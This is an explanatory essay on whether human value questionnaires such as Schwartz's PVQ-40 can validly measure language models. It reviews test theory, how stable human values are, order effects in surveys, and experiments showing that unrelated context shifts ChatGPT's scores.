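# Giving human psychological questionnaires to language models: which assumptions about the respondent fail

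## What a questionnaire assumes about the person who answers

A psychological questionnaire is a set of short questions or statements, known as items, that a person answers on a fixed scale. Psychologists combine the answers into a score and treat it as a measure of a trait, meaning a lasting disposition such as extraversion or a value such as the importance someone attaches to tradition. They designed and tested these questionnaires for use with people. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given them to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by computing what is likely to come next. The researcher enters each item as text, scores the model's answers with the usual scoring key, and gets a number that looks like a person's score. Whether it means the same thing depends on conditions that psychologists usually take for granted in a human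 respondent.

Researchers still have several reasons to give these questionnaires to language models. Some want to describe a model. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) reviews an early study in which Miotto and colleagues used two questionnaires to estimate the personality and values of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Others are concerned with safety. Li and colleagues gave GPT-3 the Short Dark Triad, a test of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and a high score would be a reason to examine a model more closely before releasing it. Social scientists want stand-ins for human participants. Argyle and colleagues prompted a model with the backstories of real people from earlier studies and tried to reproduce those people's answers.

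A safety assessor needs a questionnaire score to remain valid in conversations that nobody has tried yet. Someone simulating a population needs the score to change when, and only when, the simulated person changes.

### From forty answers to ten scores

The forty-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40) is a good example because experiments on context in language models have relied on it. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed it from a theory of ten basic values, which he takes to be goals that people rank by importance and that guide them across situations. The table lists the ten values in shortened form, with the number of items for each in the scoring key from Corbelli's published software, *Compute personal values from PVQ-40 data*.

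| Value | Central goal | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | 4 |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty, challenge | 3 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 3 |
| Achievement | Success by social standards | 4 |
| Power | Status, control over people and resources | 3 |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | 5 |
| Conformity | Restraint of impulses that would upset others or break norms | 4 |
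| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 4 |
| Benevolence | Welfare of the people one is close to | 4 |
| Universalism | Welfare of all people and of nature | 6 |

The ten values form a circle. Neighbouring values, such as power and achievement, are easy to pursue together, while opposite values tend to conflict. For example, someone who pursues personal success will often have less time for people who need help. Schwartz (2023), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, a chapter that dates from 2003, reports this structure in samples from 67 nations.

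Each item is a portrait of a person in one or two sentences. An item measuring power, for example, describes a man who finds it important to be rich and wants expensive things. Respondents say how much the person resembles them by choosing one of six options, which run from "very much like me" through milder steps such as "somewhat like me" down to "not like me at all". The items need not use the word "value". *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) explicitly states the method's assumption that people can recognise their own values when they compare themselves with others, even if they have no abstract idea of what those values are.

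Scoring begins by turning the six options into numbers, here from 1 for "not like me at all" to 6 for "very much like me". (The direction is a convention. GESIS, a German institute for social-science data, lists the short European version of the questionnaire with 1 for "very much like me", so anyone comparing studies has to check.) The scorer then averages the answers that belong to each value and subtracts the respondent's average over all forty items:

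score for a value = mean of the answers to that value's items − mean of all 40 answers

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anna answers the four benevolence items with 5, 6, 5 and 4, and the three power items with 3, 4 and 2. Her averages are 5.0 and 3.0. If her average over the whole form is 4.2, subtracting it gives scores of +0.8 for benevolence and −1.2 for power. Ben answers each of the forty items one step lower than Anna. His averages are 4.0 and 2.0 and his overall average is 3.2, so his scores are also +0.8 and −1.2.

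The subtraction is meant to make Anna and Ben's scores the same. Borg and Bardi describe it as centering each person's ratings on that person's own mean. Some people call nearly everything important, and others stay near the middle of the scale. Schwartz argues that researchers must correct for this because trade-offs between values steer behaviour, so they should measure the values' relative importance. He mentions that they could instead leave the scores alone and enter each person's mean as a covariate. His manual for a later version, *Coding and analyzing PVQ-RR data (instructions for the revised Portrait Values Questionnaire)* (2016), lists which analyses should use centering and which should not.

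Centering makes the ten scores, weighted by their numbers of items, sum to zero, so no score can change alone. Suppose a respondent answers the six universalism items one step higher than before and leaves the other 34 answers unchanged. The overall mean rises by 6/40, or 0.15, so the universalism score goes up by 0.85 and each of the other nine scores drops by 0.15. All ten scores can therefore shift when only the answers about one value have changed.

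### True score and error

Nobody thinks that a single administration captures a trait exactly. The standard way to express this is classical test theory, whose basic equation is

X = T + E

Here X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. As Brennan (2021) remarks, the equation is deceptively simple, because nobody can observe T or E. It becomes useful once we define T as the average X would have over infinitely many replications of the same measurement. It follows that E averages zero.

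Error also has to be unsystematic. The course text *Classical Test Theory* gives the conditions: error is uncorrelated with the true score, and the errors of two parallel measurements are uncorrelated with each other. Under these conditions the variance of the observed scores splits neatly into a true part and an error part, and reliability is the share that is true:

reliability = variance of T / variance of X = 1 − variance of E / variance of X

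Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements agree (Lewis, 2018). Researchers estimate it by asking the same people twice, or from coefficient alpha, which rises with the number of items in a scale and the correlations among them. For the PVQ-40, Schwartz reports an average alpha of .64 across the ten values, with a range from .47 to .75. These alphas are modest, partly by design, because each value has only a few items and they cover different sides of it (wealth and authority, for instance, both belong to power). Schwartz reports higher correlations, from .62 to .88, when the same students filled in the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart in Israel and six weeks apart in Germany.

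Reliability is a ratio of variances across respondents, so it needs respondents who differ. A single language model has only one true score, so the variance of T is zero, and so is the reliability, however steadily the model answers. Researchers must either create variation, for instance by telling the model to simulate many different people, or compare the ten values with one another within a single respondent.

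"Replication" is also harder to define for a model. For a person it means roughly the same questionnaire on another ordinary day, but for a model the researcher has to decide what may differ between runs, which might include the order of the answer options or the conversation before the questionnaire. Suppose a chat about chess raises a model's answers on all five security items. This breaks the condition that errors be uncorrelated, and averaging the items won't reduce the shift, so it will look like part of the trait.

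Even if the scores were highly reliable, we would still need to establish what they measure, which is the question of validity. Bandalos (2018), in *Measurement Theory and Applications for the Social Sciences*, warns that no definition of validity satisfies everyone in the debate, then quotes the professional standards for testing in the United States, which define it as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. On this definition, validity is a property of particular interpretations of PVQ-40 scores rather than of the questionnaire itself. Decades of evidence show that we can learn something about a German student from a high power score, but that evidence does not transfer to a chatbot with the same score, so researchers have to collect new evidence for chatbots.

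### What has to hold of the respondent

Much of the human evidence rests on assumptions so ordinary that researchers rarely write them down. Five of them matter here.

1. There is one continuing respondent. The forty answers come from the same person, and that person will still be there next week with much the same priorities.
2. Unrelated prior text has little effect. Whatever the respondent happened to read or discuss just before, if it had nothing to do with the trait, the answers come out about the same.
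3. The items are locally independent. Once we know how strongly the respondent holds the value, the answer to one item tells us nothing further about the answer to another.
4. The content of the items drives the answers. The respondent reads the portrait and reacts to what it describes, and would give the same answer if the boxes stood in a different order.
5. Self-report has some connection with behaviour. People who describe themselves as caring about others act, on average, a little more as if they did.

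The design of Schwartz's questionnaires assumes one continuing respondent. He defines a value as something that transcends specific actions and situations, and his questionnaires deliberately name no situation. He had seen how items tied to current conditions can affect results. A popular four-item survey measure of "materialist" values included the goal of fighting rising prices, and Clarke and colleagues showed that replacing it with the goal of creating jobs changed how many respondents counted as materialists. The direction of the change depended on whether people were worried about inflation or unemployment at the time. In the 2021 repository, Schwartz allows that a person's priorities at work or in the family may vary around their general ones. But the questionnaire is meant to measure the general priorities, so it works only if the respondent has them.

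Kovač and colleagues call the corresponding habit in AI research the "LLM as an individual" metaphor (LLM stands for large language model). The habit is hard to avoid because even a sentence such as "the model scores high on benevolence" implies a single respondent.

Local independence has a compact form. If a₁ and a₂ are the answers to two items and θ is the respondent's level on the trait, then

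P(a₁, a₂ | θ) = P(a₁ | θ) · P(a₂ | θ)

where P(a₁ | θ) stands for the probability of the answer a₁ given θ. Two benevolence answers do correlate across people, but only because both depend on benevolence. Classical test theory has a close relative of this condition for whole tests: in the model that Lewis sets out for two tests, the observed scores are independent once their true scores are known. The condition fails when a respondent answers item 12 in a certain way because of what they said on item 7. Human respondents do this to some extent, which is why survey designers care about question order.

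Schwartz acknowledges that self-reported values might be mostly lip service, and he considers it critical to show that they relate to behaviour. His evidence is respectable but uneven. In a sample of 200 Israelis, power scores correlated at .42 with problems of domineering behaviour. Among more than 3,000 South Africans, the strongest positive correlation between any value and alcohol use was .12, for hedonism. The link between a value score and a particular act can therefore be weak even in humans, and it would be unfair to demand a strong one from a model. But there has to be some link, or the score describes only how the respondent fills in questionnaires.

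### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. That text is its context, which includes the developer's or researcher's instructions, the conversation so far, and the questionnaire item itself. For a bare model without added memory, only the context can differ from one occasion to the next, because the parameters stay as the developer fixed them in training.

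In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) place a questionnaire item at the end of a conversation, with a short instruction and six options lettered A to F. They begin the model's reply with the word "Answer", a colon and an opening bracket, so that a letter is by far the most likely continuation. They then compare the probabilities of the six letters and record the most probable one as the answer. They score the answers as they would a person's, including subtracting the respondent's mean.

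We can write the probability of an answer as P(answer | c, item), where c is all the context apart from the item. A researcher can record the most likely option, as Kovač and colleagues do, or draw one at random according to these probabilities. Taking the most likely option can exaggerate small effects of context and hide large ones. Suppose, again with invented figures, that "like me" has a probability of 0.41 and "somewhat like me" 0.39. A tiny change in context can reverse their order and lower the recorded answer by a whole point. But if "like me" falls from 0.90 to 0.50 and is still the most likely option, the recorded answer stays the same despite the large change in probability.

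The assumption about unrelated prior text now has an exact form. For every answer option,

P(answer | c, item) ≈ P(answer | c′, item)

whenever c and c′ are both unrelated to the trait. This is the central assumption behind any general claim of the kind "model M has value profile V", where a value profile is the set of all ten scores, read as an order of priorities. For people, Kovač and colleagues put it informally: one does not expect the content of a random conversation to have a drastic influence on most people's answers about their values. They and others have tested it on models with conversations about jokes, chess or grammar.

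How close the two sides of the formula must be to satisfy the ≈ sign depends on the use. A researcher who reports only the order of the ten values can ignore shifts too small to reorder them, but one who compares two models' average scores cannot ignore a shift as large as the gap between the models. The researcher also has to judge whether a context is "unrelated", meaning that the text does not mention the trait and nobody meant it to change the answers. The assumption covers only unrelated contexts. If the prompt tells the model to be Gandalf, the wizard from Tolkien's novels, his values should show up in the answers, and this would not count against the measurement.

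A model may favour a particular letter or whichever of the six options comes first, so researchers shuffle the options. In their 2023 experiments, Kovač and colleagues repeated each questionnaire with 50 random orders of the answers, which for the PVQ-40 meant 2,000 separate queries per context. Shuffling stops a preference for a letter from favouring any one answer, but the resulting scores may still not reflect an opinion. If a model always picks A, its answers spread evenly over the six points across many shuffles, each item averages about 3.5, and all ten scores lie close to zero after the subtraction. The 50 runs also all come from a single respondent, so the spread among them shows how much the order of the options matters for that model. A small spread is no evidence about how the model would answer after a different conversation.

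The researcher must also decide what the model sees along with each item. In fresh-context administration, the researcher asks each item separately, so the context holds no other items or earlier answers. Both sets of experiments by Kovač and colleagues work this way. In 2024 they asked every item in parallel, each after the same simulated conversation. This removes one threat to local independence, since no answer can depend on an earlier one, but the shared conversation can still shift the answers to all forty items together.

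In sequential administration the researcher asks the items one after another and leaves the earlier ones in place. The answer to the twentieth item then comes from

P(answer₂₀ | c, item₁, answer₁, …, item₁₉, answer₁₉, item₂₀)

and the first nineteen answers have become part of the context for the next. Here a model can agree with itself simply because its previous answers are in front of it, so consistency across items is weaker evidence of a trait than it would be in fresh contexts.

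Sequential administration is nevertheless the method that resembles how people take a questionnaire. The human alphas and retest correlations for the PVQ-40 both come from respondents who remembered at least some of their earlier answers as they moved from one portrait to the next.

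## How much human answers depend on what came before

People's answers also shift with circumstances. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that one question can change the answer to the next, and people's values change as they grow up. The assumption that unrelated prior text has little effect is therefore an approximation even for humans, and judging language models fairly requires some idea of how good that approximation is. Bardi, Lee and colleagues remark in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* that their field assumed adults' values were relatively stable, although few studies had checked. Most studies since then follow people over months or years, much longer than the few minutes between a conversation and a questionnaire.

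### Three measures of stability

Suppose the same people fill in the PVQ-40 twice. Mean-level change is the shift in the group's average score on a value, often given as Cohen's d:

d = (M₂ − M₁) / s

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, and s is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Suppose Clara, David and Eva score 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 on benevolence in spring, and 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2 in autumn. The average rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4 both times, so d = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. But the same rise of 0.2 would give d = 2 in a group with a standard deviation of 0.1. Two values of d are therefore comparable only if their denominators measure the same kind of spread.

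Rank-order stability is the correlation, across respondents, between their scores on one value on the two occasions:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are respondent i's first and second scores, and x̄ and ȳ are the group averages. Despite the name, researchers often correlate the scores themselves rather than the ranks. Clara, David and Eva all rose by the same amount, so r = 1 even though d = 0.5. If Clara and David had swapped scores instead and Eva's had stayed the same, the autumn scores would have been 0.6, 0.2 and 1.0. The average would not have moved, so d = 0, but r would have dropped to 0.5, which shows how a study that reports only averages can miss a great deal of change.

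Ipsative stability uses the same formula within one person. Each pair is now that person's two scores on one of the ten values, so r measures whether the order of priorities has held. For an example with only three values, suppose Eva scores +1 on benevolence, 0 on security and −1 on power in spring, and +1, −1 and 0 in autumn. Her top priority is unchanged but the other two have swapped, which gives r = 0.5. Researchers compute r for every respondent and average the results.

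An ipsative correlation can be high just because people tend to have similar priorities. Most people put benevolence well above power, so the profiles of two strangers will usually correlate positively. Psychologists can correct for this by subtracting the group's average profile from each person's and correlating what is left, known as the distinctive profile. Vecchione, Spagnolo and colleagues (2026), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, followed 465 high-school students for three years, using a later questionnaire that separates 19 values. The average stability was .66 for the overall profile and .45 for the distinctive one, so a good part of the stability in the overall profile came from priorities that the students shared.

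### Stability over months and years

The table gives the human figures that Kovač and colleagues assembled in 2023 to compare language models against. The rank-order figures are averages over the ten values, and the ipsative figures are averages over respondents.

| Respondents | Time between questionnaires | Rank-order stability | Ipsative stability | Lowest and highest individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
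| Pupils aged 10 at the start | 2 years | .57 | .66 | −.27 to 1.00 |
| Adults aged 20 at the start | 8 years | .66 | .59 | −.30 to .89 |
| Swedish soldiers | 6 months, on tour in Afghanistan | .82 | .75 | −.47 to .98 |

People varied widely around the averages. In each group, at least one respondent's second profile was partly the opposite of the first, while another respondent's hardly changed.

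The figures for the pupils come from *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020), a study in which 382 children were questioned six times. Self-direction and hedonism rose most, by about a third of a standard deviation. Conformity, security, benevolence and universalism stayed level on average, and tradition fell slightly. In the compilation by Kovač and colleagues, ipsative stability at this age is lower over longer intervals, averaging .83 after three months and .66 after two years.

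In the original article, Vecchione and colleagues report rank-order coefficients from .39 for hedonism to .77 for power, whereas the compilation by Kovač and colleagues lists .39 under achievement and .77 under security. This looks like a mistake in copying the columns, and it doesn't affect the average of .57. The ipsative figures are harder to reconcile. According to the original abstract, the correlation was at least .85 for 75% of the pupils, so the median must be at least .85, but the compilation lists .72. If the abstract is right, the compilation's table understates how stable the children were.

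There is also a complication that works the other way. Vecchione and colleagues corrected their rank-order coefficients for measurement error, which raises them. The textbook correction is

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

If both reliabilities were .64, the average alpha that Schwartz reports for the PVQ-40, a corrected correlation of .57 would correspond to an observed one of only about .36. This figure is only an illustration, because the study may have used a more elaborate method and its scales may have been more reliable. But anyone who compares a model's uncorrected correlations with the children's corrected ones is holding the model to a higher standard.

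*Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, by Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, followed 270 people from about age 20 to 28. Rank-order stability averaged .69 over the first four years and .77 over the next four, so people's values seem to become more stable as they get older. For three-quarters of the participants, the within-person correlation exceeded .45 in the first period and .61 in the second. On average, power and the values concerned with order and other people's welfare rose, while achievement fell. According to Kovač and colleagues, the largest mean-level change over the eight years was in conformity (d = 0.53).

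The soldiers are the most striking case. Sundberg questioned 320 of them before and after their tour, and their values barely changed. Kovač and colleagues label this row "war", but *Values and Attitudes across Peace Operations*, a survey and interview study of two Swedish contingents in northern Afghanistan, notes that the soldiers saw only limited combat. It also gives reason to expect stability, since the deployment suited the people who had chosen it and some of the values were part of how they saw themselves as soldiers. The result shows that values can stay stable through six months in a very different environment, but it is weak evidence about the effects of heavy fighting.

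Values seem roughly as stable as other psychological traits. A meta-analysis by Roberts and DelVecchio found retest correlations of .54 to .70 for the five broad personality traits in young adulthood and midlife. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* followed 864 adults over three years and found rank-order stability nearly as high for values as for personality, though it used scales other than Schwartz's.

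### Deliberate attempts to change values

Experiments in which participants read or watch something and then answer are closer to the situation of a language model. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks* (Russo, Danioni and colleagues, 2022) reviews experiments of this kind and describes values as relatively stable but not immutable. Kovač and colleagues use two of the experiments as human comparisons.

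In *Convincing Yourself to Care About Others*, Arieli, Grant and Sagiv (2014) tried to make students value benevolence more. In three experiments with 142 undergraduates, they compared exercises about the importance of helping others with exercises about recognising flexibility. The exercises combined self-persuasion, people's wish to stay consistent, and priming, which means bringing an idea to mind so that it influences a later judgement. The biggest effect, as Kovač and colleagues summarise it, was a rise in benevolence of d = 0.53 after participants read scientific testimony that people are more cooperative and compassionate than most of us think, and that helping others benefits the helper in the long run.

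That number is imprecise. If it compares the two groups, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0.2 to 0.9 even if all 142 students had taken part in a single experiment. The comparison group also did a set of exercises before answering, so a difference between the groups reflects the benevolence message rather than the effect of doing something first.

Döring and Hillbrink (2015), in *Into the Wild?*, showed adolescents aged 13 to 15 a 33-minute film of nature and adventure scenes. The film was meant to strengthen self-direction and universalism and to weaken conformity and security. In the figures that Kovač and colleagues extracted, conformity fell by 0.52, security fell by 0.25 and universalism rose by 0.40, but self-direction rose by only 0.10. Tradition, which the film was not meant to change, rose by 0.23. Even in people, a stimulus can have a side effect larger than one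 of its intended effects.

These two experiments were designed to shift a value, and the largest shift was about half a standard deviation. Some of that shift may not be a change in values, because a student who has just read that compassion is common and rewarding can guess which answer the experimenter hopes for. Kovač and colleagues also point out that how long such changes last is an open question.

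### Earlier questions, mood and weather

Much of the human evidence on immediate context comes from surveys of opinions and life satisfaction rather than values. *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (Schuman and Presser, 1981) discusses a pair of questions from 1948. Interviewers asked Americans whether the United States should let communist reporters in to report the news as they saw it, and whether communist countries should let American reporters in on the same terms. Only 36% agreed to admit communist reporters when that question came first, compared with 73% when it came second. People who had just demanded access for their own reporters found it awkward to refuse the other side. Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment in 1980 and found a smaller but still substantial difference, 55% against 75%.

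Earlier questions can also change what people take into account. Strack, Martin and Schwarz (1988), in *Priming and Communication*, asked students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The two answers were practically unrelated (r = −.12) when the happiness question came first, but correlated at .66 when the dating question came first. Schimmack and Oishi (2005), in *The Influence of Chronically and Temporarily Accessible Information on Life Satisfaction Judgments*, pooled the experiments on such order effects and found that the effects were small on average. The dating result, which became a standard example of how fragile self-reports are, is therefore better read as an extreme case than as a typical one. Schimmack and Oishi attribute the small average effect to people judging their lives mostly by things already on their minds, such as family or health, so that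 a preceding question adds little.

Order effects also turn up in large representative samples. In a Gallup poll in 1997, 50% of respondents called Bill Clinton honest when his name came first, and 57% did when they had just judged Al Gore. For Gore the figure was 68% when he came first and 60% after Clinton. Each man's rating moved towards the other's. Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014), in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, analysed 70 national surveys that had asked pairs of yes-or-no questions in both orders. They found a regularity:

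P(yes to A, no to B) + P(no to A, yes to B) is the same in both orders

The order of two questions can change how many people say yes to each, but the share who say yes to one and no to the other stays about the same. The researchers had derived this prediction from the mathematics of quantum probability, which they used to model judgement, not to make a claim about physics in the brain.

In all these cases the earlier question is obviously relevant to the later one, so weather is a better test of whether irrelevant influences change people's answers. In a small study, *Mood, Misattribution, and Judgments of Well-Being*, Schwarz and Clore (1983) telephoned people on sunny and rainy days. Those reached on sunny days reported being more satisfied with their lives, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather, presumably because people then recognised where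 their mood came from and discounted it. In *Does Life Seem Better on a Sunny Day?*, Lucas and Lawless (2013) compared life-satisfaction answers from more than a million Americans with the weather on the day of the interview and found no reliable effect. The later result deserves far more weight, at least for weather, but it doesn't rule out that a strong mood from another source would change the answers.

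Centering each respondent's answers gives a value questionnaire a further safeguard, because a mood can then affect the ten scores only by making some values more appealing than others.

### Text that has nothing to do with values

None of this directly measures what a chat about chess does to someone's answers on the PVQ-40. Kovač and colleagues cite no human experiment for their expectation that a random conversation would make little difference. Their human comparisons concern growing up, a military deployment and deliberate persuasion. The argument is that if even these change people's values only to a limited extent, a chat about chess should change them less, which is plausible but still an inference.

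Retest correlations give a rough upper limit on how much answers depend on what came before. Students read, talk and worry about many things between two sessions, and whatever they were doing before a session can raise or lower their scores. In classical test theory, the retest correlation r estimates the stable share of the variance, so the remaining 1 − r combines the influence of what came before with all other error. Schwartz found correlations of .62 to .88 over two and six weeks, which leaves 12% to 38% of the variance. The combined influence therefore has a standard deviation, found by taking the square root, of about 0.35 to 0.6 times the standard deviation of scores across people.

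This ceiling is not very low, since under it what came before could still shift a person's score by a third of a standard deviation. But the real effect of unrelated reading and talking must be smaller, because the same 12% to 38% also includes hesitation between two boxes, misread items and any real change in values over those weeks. The calculation also covers only influences that differ from student to student. If the whole class had just come from a chess lesson that raised everyone's security score equally, the correlation would have been the same.

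A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign people to a few minutes of conversation about chess or grammar, give everyone the PVQ-40 immediately afterwards, and compare the groups' average scores. They would need about 63 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.5 on a given value at the usual 5% significance level, and nearly 1,600 in each group to detect a difference of d = 0.1.

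## What happens to a model's scores after unrelated text

Researchers have measured how unrelated text changes language models' scores on value questionnaires, an experiment that is missing for people. Kovač and colleagues did it first in 2023 with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT, and published a larger study of 21 models in 2024. All of these models are more than two years old, and companies have replaced them several times since, so the results are now historical. They are still the most detailed measurements of this effect.

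### Chess, C++ and gospel

In 2023 the researchers varied the surrounding text in three experiments. In the conversation experiment, ChatGPT exchanged messages with GPT-4, which was told to simulate a human using a chatbot. The researchers wrote the opening message to set the topic, which was a chess game, a history question, a poem, a grammar correction or a joke. After five more messages, they gave ChatGPT the questionnaire item as the simulated human's next message.

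The format experiment left out the conversation and presented the item itself as an ordinary chat message, a Python or C++ program, a TOML configuration file, or a document in the typesetting language LaTeX. In the Python version, the portrait was a string of text, the six options were entries in a dictionary, and the model had to complete the line of code that picks one.

In the paragraph experiment, the item followed the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article about classical music, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz, reggae or gospel.

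The researchers gave ChatGPT each item of the PVQ-40 in a fresh context, with the answer options in 50 different orders per condition. For each value, they ran an analysis of variance, which tests whether the averages in several conditions differ by more than the scatter within the conditions would explain. Because they ran ten tests, they lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005.

Conversation topics and text formats shifted scores on all ten values, and the music paragraphs shifted all except power. On a second questionnaire, which measures six cultural values such as individualism, topics and formats shifted all six and the music paragraphs shifted four. The effects on the Big Five personality traits were weaker.

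Within a condition, scores varied only because the answer options were presented in 50 different orders, so a significant result means that the topic mattered more than the order of the options. It doesn't show that chess in general has a certain effect. The study prints one transcript per topic, and if it used no others, the chess result comes from a single game in which each side had made three moves.

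The table shows three of the contrasts in full. Each figure is Cohen's d for the move from one condition to the other, so a plus sign means that the value scored higher in the condition after the arrow. (Kovač and colleagues subtract the other way round, and the shift in power between chat and C++ appears in their table as −5.86.)

| Value | Chat → C++ | Grammar → joke | Gospel → heavy metal |
|---|---|---|---|
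| Self-direction | −5.31 | −1.95 | +0.61 |
| Stimulation | +1.26 | +1.14 | +1.97 |
| Hedonism | +0.69 | +1.63 | +1.14 |
| Achievement | +2.32 | +2.42 | +1.15 |
| Power | +5.86 | +1.77 | −0.02 |
| Security | −1.81 | −1.45 | −0.78 |
| Conformity | +1.05 | −0.53 | −1.58 |
| Tradition | +1.05 | +0.39 | −2.89 |
| Benevolence | −4.00 | −1.34 | −0.94 |
| Universalism | −3.58 | −1.95 | +0.57 |
| *Ipsative correlation* | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

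One of the two figures of −1.95 is probably wrong. The published table lists identical effect sizes for universalism and self-direction in five of the ten conversation contrasts, which looks like a copying error.

The move from chat to C++ had the largest effect in the study. Power scores rose, while self-direction and benevolence scores fell. The correlation between the two value profiles averaged 0.05, so the order of priorities in chat doesn't help predict the order in C++.

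A possible explanation is that the C++ profile was nearly flat, with ChatGPT giving much the same answer to every question. If ChatGPT in chat puts benevolence high and power low, as most people do, a flat profile in C++ would lower the high scores and raise the low ones, roughly as in the table. The published correlations are slight evidence for this. Over the 50 option orders, the median correlation is exactly 0.00 both between chat and C++ and between C++ and TOML. A correlation is undefined when one profile has no variation, and software often records it as zero. Kovač and colleagues mention that some weak models give the same response to every question, but they don't report whether ChatGPT ever did so in C++. If it did, the change in scores would mean that the model had partly stopped reacting to the items, not that it had new priorities.

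In this experiment, the profile from C++ code differed most from the others. The profiles from chat, TOML and LaTeX correlate with one another at 0.68 to 0.86, while no pair that includes C++ correlates above 0.30.

The joke is also the outlier among the conversations. The profile after it correlates at 0.40 with the profile after grammar, 0.42 with the poem, 0.48 with chess and 0.52 with history. The six pairs without the joke average 0.78, slightly above the 0.75 for the Swedish soldiers before and after their tour. So the evidence that conversation reorders ChatGPT's priorities more than life experience reorders a person's comes almost entirely from one transcript.

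In that transcript, GPT-4, playing the human, slipped out of its role and wrote "As an AI chatbot, I don't have personal needs or tasks". ChatGPT sent one polite reply and was then given a questionnaire about how closely it resembles people with various needs and wishes. The remark may well have affected its answers, in which case the conversation wasn't unrelated to the questionnaire. Nobody has tested whether the remark made the difference, though deleting it and running the forty items again would be enough to find out.

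The music paragraphs changed the order of the model's priorities much less. The priorities after gospel and heavy metal, the pair that differed most, still correlate at 0.77, and the average over all fifteen pairs is 0.85. As one might expect, ChatGPT scored lower on tradition and conformity and higher on stimulation after heavy metal than after gospel. Gospel is church music, so the paragraph about it isn't wholly unrelated to tradition, and the one on hip-hop mentions the music's anti-drug and anti-violence beginnings. When the researchers instead told the model that it was an expert in one of these genres, it scored higher on tradition as an expert in gospel or classical music, and higher on power and achievement as an expert in hip-hop. A chat about chess is closer to unrelated text than any of these prompts.

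### Why the effect sizes look so large

Kovač and colleagues compared their effect sizes for ChatGPT with those they compiled for people. The largest shift for ChatGPT was d = 5.86, eleven times the largest human shift of d = 0.53. They conclude that a change of context often changes ChatGPT's values more than eight years of early adulthood change a person's.

But in the human figures, a shift is divided by the spread between people, whereas the researchers divided ChatGPT's shifts by the spread between its 50 option orders. They argue that the analogy between participants and shuffled option orders is imperfect but sound, because both make the results robust. That is true for the average, but Cohen's d also uses the spread as its unit of measurement, and the spread between option orders is not comparable to the spread between people.

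A half-point rise gives d = 0.6 for people whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.8, but d = 5 for a model whose score has a standard deviation of only 0.1 across orderings of the options. If option order had no effect on a model's score, any shift, however small, would give an infinite d. For the same shift, models that are more robust to shuffling therefore look less stable.

In the study's comparison of six models across the five text formats, OpenAssistant, an open chatbot, had the smallest average effect size (0.38) and so counted as the most stable, while gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 had the largest (1.4). Yet their profiles were about equally consistent, with ipsative correlations of 0.37 and 0.40. OpenAssistant's effect size was small because its answers depended heavily on the order of the options, which made the denominator of the effect size large. Zephyr, a small model based on Mistral's,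 ranked second by effect size (0.43) but last by ipsative correlation (0.13).

Raw scores would avoid the problem, but the study only plots them in a chart. Another of its tables allows a rough conversion. It lists the variance in scores between option orders when the prompt assigns the model some target values. These scores must run from 0 to 1, because a model that always picks the same letter would have a variance of about 0.117 on that scale, and the table lists 0.117 and 0.118 for one of the weakest models. For gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the variance is between 0.007 and 0.013, or a standard deviation of about 0.4 to 0.6 points on the six-point answer scale.

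If the spread was similar without target values, an average effect size of 1.4 means a change of format typically moved a score by 0.6 to 0.8 points. On the same assumption, the score for power would have shifted by 2.4 to 3.4 points, out of a possible 5, between chat and C++. That estimate is probably too high, because the largest of a hundred effect sizes is likely to be one where the spread was unusually small.

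A recent experiment with people gives a rough human scale for these shifts. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants discussed dilemmas with one of three language models and then answered questions about their values. Their priorities moved towards personal rather than social goals by 0.31 to 0.43 points (d = 0.37 to 0.51), which implies a standard deviation between people of about 0.84 points. When participants followed the same sequence without a language model, their scores stayed within 0.09 points of their starting values.

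Dividing ChatGPT's shifts by 0.84 gives d = 0.7 to 1 for a typical change of format, and d = 3 to 4 for the value "power" in the C++ format. These figures are approximate, partly because the human score combines several values into one. They suggest that a weaker form of the study's main claim is correct. Changing the format moved ChatGPT's scores further than deliberate persuasion usually moves a person's, but much of the elevenfold difference comes from the choice of denominator.

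The rank-order figures in the 2023 study are even harder to compare with human ones. One calculation treats the 50 option orders as if they were 50 people. The correlation then shows whether the option order that produced the highest benevolence score after a conversation about chess also produced the highest after one about grammar. A model that ignored option order would score about zero, so a high correlation is not desirable here. The average across conversation topics is 0.36, well below any human figure.

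In a related calculation, the contexts take the place of people. A high correlation then means that each context had the same effect whatever the order of the options. For power, the correlation across text formats is 0.83, which is good evidence that format systematically affected the score. Kovač and colleagues nevertheless treat a high correlation here as a sign of stability.

The ipsative correlations are the fairest part of the comparison with humans, because each compares one set of ten scores with another and doesn't depend on who or what else was in the sample.

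### Twenty-one models without a persona

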